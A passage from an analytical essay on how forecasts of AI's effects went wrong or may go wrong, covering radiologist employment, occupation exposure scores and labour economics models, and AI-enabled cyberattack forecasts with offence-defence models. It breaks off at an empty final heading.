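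That last remark assumed that the amount of work would stay fixed, but it grew. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman et al., 2025) estimated that Americans had 93 million CT scans in 2023, about 30% more than in 2007. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, which is linked to the American College of Radiology, counted roughly 37,500 practising radiologists in the United States in 2023. It projected that the number would grow by about a quarter by 2055, even without additional training places.

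Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in September 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists put the shortage of consultant radiologists at 29% in 2024. A professional body has an interest in reporting shortages, but the rise in American pay also suggests a shortage, because employers do not usually raise pay that much for workers they expect to stop needing.

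In a May 2025 email to The New York Times, Hinton said that his 2016 statement had been too broad, because he had meant it to cover only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI widely, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since the forecast, to more than 400.

### What the advice left out

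Hinton's narrower claim would not have supported the advice even if it had come true on schedule. In *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*, Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) observed radiologists at three hospitals in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to colleagues, supervising examinations, performing procedures and teaching.

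Suppose software halves the time radiologists spend interpreting scans, and their other work grows in line with the number of scans. The work per scan then falls by 18%, and a 22% rise in scans restores the total workload. If the software did all the interpretation, scans would have to rise by 56%. Even without such a large increase, a hospital would still need radiologists for the other work, which is nearly two thirds of what they do now.

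Faster scans can bring about some of that increase. When a result takes days, a doctor orders a scan only if the patient can wait for it. When it takes minutes, the scan becomes a routine way to rule things out. Mousa describes hospitals' earlier move from film to digital images, which let radiologists work much faster, and notes that imaging per insured American rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2008. Digital images were not the only cause, since American doctors and hospitals often earn more by ordering more tests. (How strongly demand responds to a lower price is the elasticity of demand, which matters for job forecasts in general.)

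Rules also kept radiologists in their jobs. American law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, insurers generally pay for a physician's interpretation, and some malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Most of these rules were not a reaction to AI, because they existed before it. The forecast went wrong here by ignoring rules that stayed constant.

The advice may also have discouraged students from choosing radiology. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit et al., 2020) surveyed 484 students, and 49% said that AI made them less likely to choose the specialty. If enough of them had acted on that, the forecast would have helped create a shortage of radiologists and so raised the value of a job that was expected to disappear. This cannot have mattered much in the United States, at least,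 because hospitals there offer a limited number of training places and fill nearly all of them. A student who was put off mostly left a place for someone else.

If the United States had followed the advice to stop training radiologists, the first missing group would have been due to start work in about 2022, because radiologists there train for at least five years after medical school. At roughly 1,100 new radiologists a year, the country would have had about 5,500 fewer by the end of 2026, or about 15% of the present number.

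### Weak tools or strong reactions?

For the first several years, the forecast about radiologists was wrong more because of the tools' limits than because of how people reacted to them. People can react to AI only after it changes something, such as the cost of reading a scan or the time it takes, and until recently most hospitals used it for a few narrow tasks, if at all. An ageing population and the habits of emergency departments would have increased the number of scans even without AI.

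Early systems did well on their developers' own tests. In 2017 a team at Stanford University announced CheXNet, a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the four radiologists they compared it with. Within a year, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) showed that such systems could do worse on X-rays from other hospitals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the paper's model scored 0.93 on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training images and 0.82 on X-rays from a hospital that had not. The score fell partly because the model could identify which hospital an image came from and used that to predict pneumonia, since some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others.

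In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's assessments of chest X-rays and found that this did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the AI's assessments too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated those assessments as independent evidence, even though both were based on the same image. The radiologists' reaction to the AI reduced the benefit of an accurate tool.

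In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial used AI to score each mammogram for risk, then sent those with the highest risk to two radiologists and the rest to one. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång et al., 2023) reported that this cut readings by 44% among about 80,000 women and detected slightly more cancers. Later results, published in The Lancet in 2026, showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. So a health service can already save a lot of reading time while keeping the rule that a doctor looks at every image.

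General-purpose models have improved quickly too. On *Radiology's Last Exam*, a September 2025 test of fifty difficult cases, radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%. Anyone who thinks radiologists have kept their jobs mainly because AI is weaker is relying on a gap that had narrowed sharply by the end of 2025.

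The remaining explanations are demand, the other parts of the job and the rules, and what happened to tellers is a reason not to treat any of them as permanent. Radiologists are now cited as a reassuring example, much as tellers were. That example holds only while a physician has to read and sign every report, just as the tellers' example held only while customers visited branches. The requirement has begun to loosen in Europe, where a system called ChestLink was approved in 2022 to report on some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. If a health service let software clear 40% of its scans this way, the number of scans would have to rise by two thirds for radiologists to have as many to read as before.

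## Forecasts of how many jobs AI will remove

Hinton's forecast covered one occupation. Forecasts for a whole economy cover hundreds, too many for researchers to time workers in each. Researchers instead score each occupation on its *exposure*, the share of its tasks that a technology could do or speed up. An exposure score is at best an estimate of the direct effect, but people often read it as a count of jobs lost.

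### How to build an exposure score

The modern debate began with *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if they could not. They then chose nine O*NET ratings for things machines did badly, such as working with the fingers, being original and negotiating. They trained a statistical classifier on the ratings and marks of the 70 occupations, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne called every occupation above 70%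 "high risk" and added up the people who worked in them to get the 47%.

*The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, classed 47% of US jobs as at high risk of automation. It described these jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. It also said that it was not estimating how many jobs would actually be lost, which would depend on wages, regulation and politics. MIT Technology Review's 2013 headline called nearly half of US jobs "vulnerable", which is close to the paper's claim. By 2015 the BBC had a web page, *Will a robot take your job?*, that gave readers a percentage for their own occupation, and many people retold the finding as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years. American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. That growth counts against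 the retellings, but the paper had not forecast total employment.

The paper did get the technology wrong. It gave waiters a 94% chance of being automatable and developers of software applications about 4%, but language models have since turned out to be much better at writing code than at the physical work of waiting tables. The results also depended on whether the method scored whole occupations or individual workers' jobs. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), kept the 70% cut-off but used survey data on what individual workers did, and found only 9% of American jobs above it. People with the same job title do different things, and most of them do something that is hard to automate.

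Later scores start from tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, first published in 2023, Eloundou and colleagues asked human raters and the language model GPT-4 to label about 19,000 O*NET tasks. A task was labeled E1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took with no loss of quality, E2 if that would require extra software built around the model, and E0 otherwise. Suppose a paralegal's job has ten equally long tasks, of which two are E1, six are E2 and two are E0. The strictest score counts only E1 tasks and gives 0.2. The most generous counts E1 and E2 tasks and gives 0.8. The middle score, called β in the paper, counts each E2 task as half and gives 0.5.

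Fewer than 2% of jobs had more than half of their tasks exposed under the strict score, compared with just over 46% under the generous one. The second figure is close to Frey and Osborne's 47% only by coincidence, because the two measure different things. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes such estimates as an upper bound on the share of tasks that AI could automate. However, they are a bound only on what raters in 2023 thought possible, and someone still has to spend time on a task that takes half as long.

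Tests on real work don't settle how many jobs AI will remove either, because the results depend heavily on the size of the assignment. Tawil reports two results from March 2026. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's answers as good as or better than a human's 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take people several days, the best system matched the human standard on about 4% of projects. Stronger models have come out since, but an employer who wants to replace a whole worker needs a system that can complete projects of the longer kind.

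### Half of entry-level office jobs

Unlike exposure scores, a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a deadline. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20%. Hemmadi (2026), in *Any huge productivity boom from AI will take longer than tech expects*, observed in April 2026 that nothing close to this had happened. That was too early to judge the forecast wrong, because the period Amodei named runs until May 2030.

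Amodei considered one reaction to the loss of jobs, the creation of new ones, and judged that it would be too small or too slow. Tawil quotes him as willing to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the lost ones. His reasons are that AI is improving within years where earlier machines took decades, that it threatens junior staff in many fields at once, and that developers are quickly fixing its weaknesses. His forecast is also meant to warn governments so that they prepare, and if they do so effectively, it could turn out to be partly wrong.

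### The simplest correction

A forecaster who has an exposure score can get from tasks to jobs in a few steps. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill two thirds of the working day, the whole job takes two thirds as long as before, and each worker produces 1.5 times as much. Call this factor A. If labour is the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to 1/A of what it was. Customers respond according to the *elasticity of demand*, ε, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If ε is the same at every price, the quantity sold grows by a factor of A^ε. Each unit needs only 1/A as much labour, so employment changes by

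A^ε × 1/A = A^(ε−1)

With A = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, employment is 1.5^(−0.5) ≈ 0.82 of its old level, a fall of about 18%. With ε = 1.5 it is 1.5^0.5 ≈ 1.22, a rise of about 22%. The same software, working equally well in both cases, removes nearly a fifth of the jobs in one industry and adds more than a fifth in another. Holding demand constant amounts to setting ε at zero, which gives a fall of 33%. (The surveyors who ended up with 80,000 hours of work after the drone doubled their speed had customers with an elasticity of about 0.68.)

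Low elasticities of demand are easy to find. Tawil gives the example of a supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one person to watch over them. Automatic checkouts lead hardly anyone to buy more food, so three of the four jobs disappear.

The formula overstates how much AI lowers prices, because labour is rarely the whole price. Suppose labour is 60% of the price and other costs stay the same. With A = 1.5, the labour cost of each unit falls by a third, so the price falls by only 20%.

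| Elasticity of demand | Change in jobs if labour is the whole price | Change in jobs if labour is 60% of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −33% | −33% |
| 0.5 | −18% | −25% |
| 1 | 0% | −17% |
| 1.5 | +22% | −7% |
| 2 | +50% | +4% |

In the right-hand column, the elasticity must be at least about 1.8 for the industry to keep its workers. It must be higher if firms keep part of the saving as profit or spend part of it on AI subscriptions.

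The elasticity of demand also changes over time. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen examined the American cotton, steel and car industries. In each, employment rose for decades while machines made workers far more productive, then fell while productivity kept rising. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes and bought more as soon as the price dropped. Their grandchildren already had plenty of clothes, so further price drops increased sales less. An economist who used an elasticity estimated from the early decades to forecast employment in the later ones would have predicted growth instead of decline.

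The formula also describes one industry at a time. Customers who spend less on legal work have more to spend on holidays, and that money employs people whom a calculation about lawyers leaves out. John Maynard Keynes misjudged this kind of response for a whole economy. In 1930 he suggested that within a century people might work fifteen hours a week. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reports that American output per hour grew about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, while annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. Keynes was roughly right about the technology, but people took most of the gain as more goods and services, whether because they wanted them or, as Dasdan argues, because competition kept firms from shortening working hours.

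Finally, A^(ε−1) applies only if each extra unit of output still requires some human labor. If AI does the entire task, higher demand for the product means more computers rather than more jobs, however elastic that demand is, so economists need a different model.

### Displacement and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo developed the usual one. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) they treat production as a line of tasks running from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, where every task takes an equal share of spending, people's share of total income is N − I, so

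total wages = (N − I) × Y

where Y is the economy's output. Automation pushes I up and takes tasks away from people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *displacement effect*. It also makes production cheaper and so raises Y, the *productivity effect*. New tasks that people do better than machines push N up, which they call *reinstatement*.

Suppose people do 60% of tasks and AI takes over a tenth of those, so N − I falls from 0.60 to 0.54. Output must then rise by 11% to keep total wages unchanged. If AI does these tasks only 20% more cheaply than people did, output rises by roughly 0.06 × 20%, or 1.2%, and total wages fall by about 9%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" because they are good enough to replace workers but not good enough to make anyone much richer. Counterintuitively, a more impressive AI could be better for workers. If it did the same tasks almost for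 free, it would raise output more, and with it the demand for everything people still do.

The early British textile industry went through both phases. When machines took over spinning, yarn became cheap and demand for weavers raised their wages. Then the power loom took over weaving, and no comparable new work appeared. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have retold this history, and according to a summary by the Chinese outlet Chao News (潮新闻, 2026), workers' real wages halved and took a generation to recover.

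New tasks do arrive in large numbers. According to Tawil, 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in occupations that had not existed in 1940. This figure is often cited as reassurance, and it is reassuring, but the shift took 78 years and averaged less than one percentage point of employment a year. If AI displaced people at that pace, new occupations could plausibly absorb them. Amodei forecasts that AI will displace entry-level office workers far faster.

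### A low forecast with the same flaw

The habit of holding things constant does not always produce frightening numbers. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. His method was to multiply the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. For the first number he took the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which implied that about 20% of tasks were exposed, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade. That left 4.6% of tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested a saving of about 15% of the total cost of each task, and

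0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.007

The same scores that led to headlines about half of all jobs also produced one of the lowest forecasts in the field. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year, but their median estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as high as that forecast.

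Acemoglu's multiplication is sound for small changes, but its inputs describe the AI of about 2023 and stay fixed until 2034. If all the exposed tasks became profitable to automate and the saving per task stayed the same, the gain would be about 3%. Better models would also raise the saving per task. Some of the improvement in models is a reaction to earlier AI, since the success of the first chatbots drew enormous investment into better ones. But most of the flaw is a misjudgement of the technology, and forecasters who expect people to adapt well can make it as easily as those who don't.

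Acemoglu has partly changed his mind. He told the Washington Post, in remarks reproduced by MIT News, that there was "an acceleration" around the turn of 2026 and that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, were much better at coding and other simple cognitive work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption. In July 2026 he joined more than 200 economists in a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Newsroom America's *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026) reports that by October CBS was naming him among economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade on the present course.

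Yet in an essay of July 2026, which the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) later published in translation, Acemoglu still expected AI to replace less than 5% of work completely over the next ten years. He argued that organisations absorb new technology slowly. His example was the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already 95% accurate in 1997 but gave consumers little benefit for the next twenty years. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the warning about unemployment. Tripling an unemployment rate of around 4% would put another 8 people in every hundred out of work, but replacing less than 5% of work would put fewer than 5 in every hundred out of work, even if none of them found another job.

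### What employment records show so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026) has the most detailed evidence on employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by β score and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

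The paper found no sign of mass job losses overall. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The paper's main figure is that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people; departures did not increase. Base pay has hardly diverged.

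A gap of 19% does not mean that AI has put 19% of these young people out of work, because the comparison holds the less exposed occupations constant when they may have absorbed people from the more exposed ones. If exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and AI prevents ten from getting jobs in the first group who then find jobs in the second, employment becomes 90 and 110, a gap of 18% with nobody unemployed. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. Displaced graduates may not be the reason the less exposed jobs grew, though, because older workers' employment in those occupations also grew.

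Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but they say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The obvious alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022 and made many firms cut back on hiring. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates did not change the 18-point gap, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of interest rates on office work.

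Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap from 18 points to about 15. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it more, to 9 points. With all three adjustments the gap is 8 points, and the margin of error includes zero. It is not clear which number to prefer. If AI is best at what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. But the smaller number is closer to the truth if the pandemic damaged graduates' skills or their job market for other reasons.

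There are two further reasons for caution. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had been losing ground since mid-2020, well before ChatGPT. About 13 of the 30 points they have lost since that peak only reversed the boom. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap for 2022 to 2024 is about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. However, young workers' employment fell most where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than as an assistant, a pattern that interest rates would be unlikely to produce. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

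*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations, conducted in 2023 and 2024, to official records of their pay and hours. The survey identified who used chatbots, so Humlum and Vestergaard could compare users with non-users in the same occupations, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Because interest rates affect both groups, this does much more to separate their effects from AI's than a study without data on who uses AI. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

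But users had saved only about 3% of their working time, so A was about 1.03, which is too small to change employment much at any plausible elasticity. The Danish result is better evidence that the tools of 2024 had changed little than that workers and firms had adapted well. It also predates the agents that made Acemoglu more worried. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that comparing users with non-users misses effects that spread between them, such as when a firm with AI takes customers from a firm without it.

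Employers' explanations for layoffs are less reliable than any of this. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (2026) reported in October that American companies had cited AI as the leading reason for layoffs so far that year. But blaming AI makes a company look more modern than blaming poor sales does. In the ADP data, young workers also lost ground through reduced hiring, not layoffs. Some firms have since changed their plans. Reinboth (2026), in *KI klaut dir erst mal nicht den Job*, writes that the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that AI would replace 700 customer service jobs, and that it is now hiring people for customer service again.

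It is still unclear whether Amodei was right. Young workers in exposed occupations are a rough stand-in for the entry-level office staff he meant. Their employment fell by about 3% a year between November 2022 and June 2026. To reach half of the 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from then on. That would be a much faster decline, but AI progress has also sped up, and a trend from the years of chatbots is weak evidence about the years of agents.

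### If AI can do the new work too

All of the corrections above depend on people still having work to do. Demand for cheaper legal work saves paralegals' jobs only if the extra work needs paralegals, and new tasks restore wages only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. Fersen (2026), in *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt*, argues that the pattern of the last two centuries, in which new jobs replaced lost ones, depended on this condition and will end when machines can do the new tasks more cheaply too. If so, an economist who expects jobs to come back because they always have is also holding constant people's advantage over machines in new tasks.

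In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages would change as AI advances toward AGI, meaning AI that can do every task a person can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI masters increasingly complex ones. Automation lowers wages by squeezing workers into fewer tasks, while investment in machines and computers raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. They can also start to fall well before that, if automation frees up workers faster than investment can make use of them.

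Restrepo, whose earlier work with Acemoglu explains how new tasks can make up for work lost to automation, reached a related conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. Firms then automate everything that growth depends on, and perhaps leave some less essential work to people. In the long run, a person's wage settles at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If an hour of an accountant's work takes $2 of computing, no employer has a reason to pay an accountant much more than $2 for it, however much accounting people want. Wages need not be lower than they are today, since that depends on how much computing a person's work would take, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

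Both results follow from demanding assumptions. AI has to do physical work as well as office work, at a low enough price, even in jobs where the law or customers may insist on a human. Nobody can test these assumptions with payroll data from 2026, in which older workers in the most exposed jobs are still doing well. Still, the argument shows that an elasticity estimated from past technologies is not enough to predict the effect of AI.

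Rapid automation can cause much of the same harm even if people keep an advantage in some kinds of work. A paralegal who loses a job at 30 may need three years to qualify for another occupation. If AI can do that work within two, the retraining is wasted, and the next choice is no safer. Even if the new job lasts, there may be too few openings when a whole cohort of junior staff is looking at once. Recovery took a generation, which was too late for many of the hand-weavers.

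## Forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks

In computer security, attackers and defenders can use the same AI. A model that finds a flaw in a program may help a criminal break in, or help the developer fix the program first. Each side also changes its methods in response to the other. A forecast of attacks therefore needs a forecast of defence.

### What British forecasters assumed about defenders

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for probabilities of at least 95%. NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people, for instance by writing fraudulent emails without the spelling mistakes that used to give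 them away. It thought more advanced uses would require expertise and good data, and were unlikely before 2025.

The forecasters did not hold defence constant. They wrote that AI used in defence would offset the threat, but that it would take more work to understand by how much. They still predicted a near-certain increase, which implies that the offset would be smaller than the direct effect, but they did not explain why. They also explicitly assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in AI.

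This forecast is hard to score. In its 2025 annual review, NCSC reported 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August, up from 89 a year earlier, although the total number of incidents it handled hardly changed. The increase fits a forecast of greater impact but does not show that AI was responsible. NCSC had said that rising volume, complexity and impact would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively, so an increase from any other cause would also have seemed to confirm the forecast.

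Attackers were also getting faster for other reasons. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which carries out the damaging part of the attack, such as locking the victim's files for ransom. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, as the groups increasingly prepared the handover in advance, which they can do without AI.

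In its second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), NCSC judged that there was a realistic possibility, meaning roughly 40 to 50%, that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change" in defences. This condition is too loose to be of much use, because defenders nearly always lag to some extent and NCSC did not say whether it meant a lag of a week or two years.

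The same assessment included two predictions that are easier to check. One was that a divide would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that did not. The other was that fully automated advanced attacks, with no skilled person involved, were unlikely by 2027.

### Capability trends measure one side

NCSC described both sides in words, while other researchers measured attack ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an estimate by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. With help from ten security professionals, the firm measured hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. It estimated that the length of task AI could complete had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested succeeded half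 the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported similar results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Using a stricter standard of 80% success, it estimated in November 2025 that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. By then AISI could hardly measure the best models, because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

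These trends alone cannot forecast attacks, because attacks also depend on defenders. Expecting attacks to double every 5.7 months because task lengths do assumes that defences will not improve. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, and Mythos Preview took over the harder of the two networks in three out of ten attempts. But both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI cautioned that its results do not show how well models would do against defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* similarly cautions that hacking competitions leave out the help that AI gives defenders.

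The trends were still a better guide than NCSC's forecast to how far automation would go. RAND found that people without security expertise can now use AI agents to solve challenges that were very difficult for novices using the chatbots of August 2025. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most used basic methods, so NCSC could reply that these were not advanced attacks. That reply became weaker on 1 December, when, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which the testers had planted no flaw. If the May 2025 forecast turns out to be wrong, it will be mainly because NCSC underestimated the technology, rather than because it ignored a reaction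 to it.

### How long a system stays exposed

A simple model shows how the two sides combine. A publicly known flaw does harm only while attackers can use it and the owner of the system has not fixed it. Suppose attackers have a working attack *a* days after the flaw becomes public, and the owner installs the patch, the software update that removes it, after *p* days. The system is then exposed for

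E = p − a

days, or not at all if the patch comes first. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Working attack | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | day 30 | day 40 | 10 |
| Only attackers speed up | day 5 | day 40 | 35 |
| Both sides work twice as fast | day 15 | day 20 | 5 |
| Patching speeds up more | day 5 | day 8 | 3 |

Exposure shrinks if the owner saves more days than the attackers. Attackers who go from 30 days to five save 25, so the owner has to save more than 25 of the original 40. If both sides become twice as fast, exposure halves, because the owner started with the longer delay and so saves more days.

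Attackers gain little from more speed once *a* is close to zero, and almost all the remaining exposure comes from the owner's delay. NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. The exception is a *zero-day*, a flaw that attackers find before anyone has a fix for it. Its *a* is negative because exposure begins before the flaw is public.

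Averages hide the divide that NCSC predicted. Suppose that 90 companies patch on day 40 and ten others on day 90. If a working attack appears on day 30, the faster companies are exposed for a total of 900 company-days and the slow ones for 600. Now suppose AI brings the attack forward to day 5 and lets the faster companies patch by day 8, while the slow ones still patch on day 90. Total exposure falls from 1,500 company-days to 1,120, but the slow companies' share of it rises from 40% to 76%.

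Harm also depends on how often attackers try. If cheaper AI lets them make twice as many attempts on each exposed day, attempts against exposed companies rise by about half, even though total exposure has fallen by a quarter. Successful attacks can therefore rise even during record patching.

### When both sides do more

The *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given what each side can do and spend. AI need not always favour the same side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, showed that the balance can shift as attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, even if neither outpaces the other.

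In their model, a piece of software has N undiscovered flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. If both find the same flaw, the defenders fix it and the attackers gain nothing. As long as neither side runs out of flaws to find, the expected number of zero-days left for the attackers is

S = A × (N − D)/N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find ten. On average, one flaw will be on both lists, leaving nine that only the attackers have found. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first, when the two sides mostly find different flaws, and helps defenders later, when they have missed few flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a border has gaps until defenders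 have enough forces to cover it.

A forecaster who extrapolated from the first half of this curve would predict ever more successful attacks. One who knew only the second half would be too relaxed about the years before the peak. (Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also argues that software security ends up favouring defence.)

The result depends on several conditions that AI affects. One is that defenders increase their effort too, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) questions this for organisations that are slow to adopt new technology. In the example with 100 flaws, if attackers go from finding ten to finding 50 while defenders stay at ten, the number of zero-days rises from nine to 45. Defenders must also find flaws faster than developers introduce them, which is harder when AI lets developers write far more code. But if both sides use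 similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that this overlap helps defenders. They concluded that the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that tools for finding flaws can help both sides and shift the balance in unpredictable ways.

The formula also treats each side's effort as fixed, but in attacker-defender games each side chooses its effort in response to the other. Some researchers doubt that it is worth asking which side the offence-defence balance favours. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says the term can refer to the likelihood of attack, the extent of damage or the difficulty of attacking, and argues that the goal is to push the balance towards defence wherever it now stands. That is sensible advice for a government,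 but a forecaster still has to estimate whether harm will rise or fall.

### The precedent of fuzzing

Defenders have taken over a flaw-finding tool before. *Fuzzing* means automatically feeding a program huge amounts of random or malformed input and recording what makes it crash. Some of the crashes reveal security flaws. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Barton Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So described the method and used it to crash between a quarter and a third of the standard programs they tried on each version of the Unix operating system. They were testing reliability, but attackers could use the same method to look for ways to break in.

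Defenders eventually used fuzzing, a way of finding crashes automatically, on a much larger scale. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes important open-source software. By May 2025, according to the project's own count, it had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 security flaws in about 1,000 projects. Someone who forecast in 1990 that fuzzing would mainly help intruders would have missed this defensive use.

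The precedent is only partly encouraging. Google's service came 26 years after Miller's experiment, and nobody knows how many of those 13,000 flaws attackers would have found on their own. Fuzzing also suits defenders unusually well, because a developer can run it before releasing a program and users benefit without doing anything. It cannot help a company that leaves a password exposed or puts off an update for a year.

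### How defenders reacted in 2026

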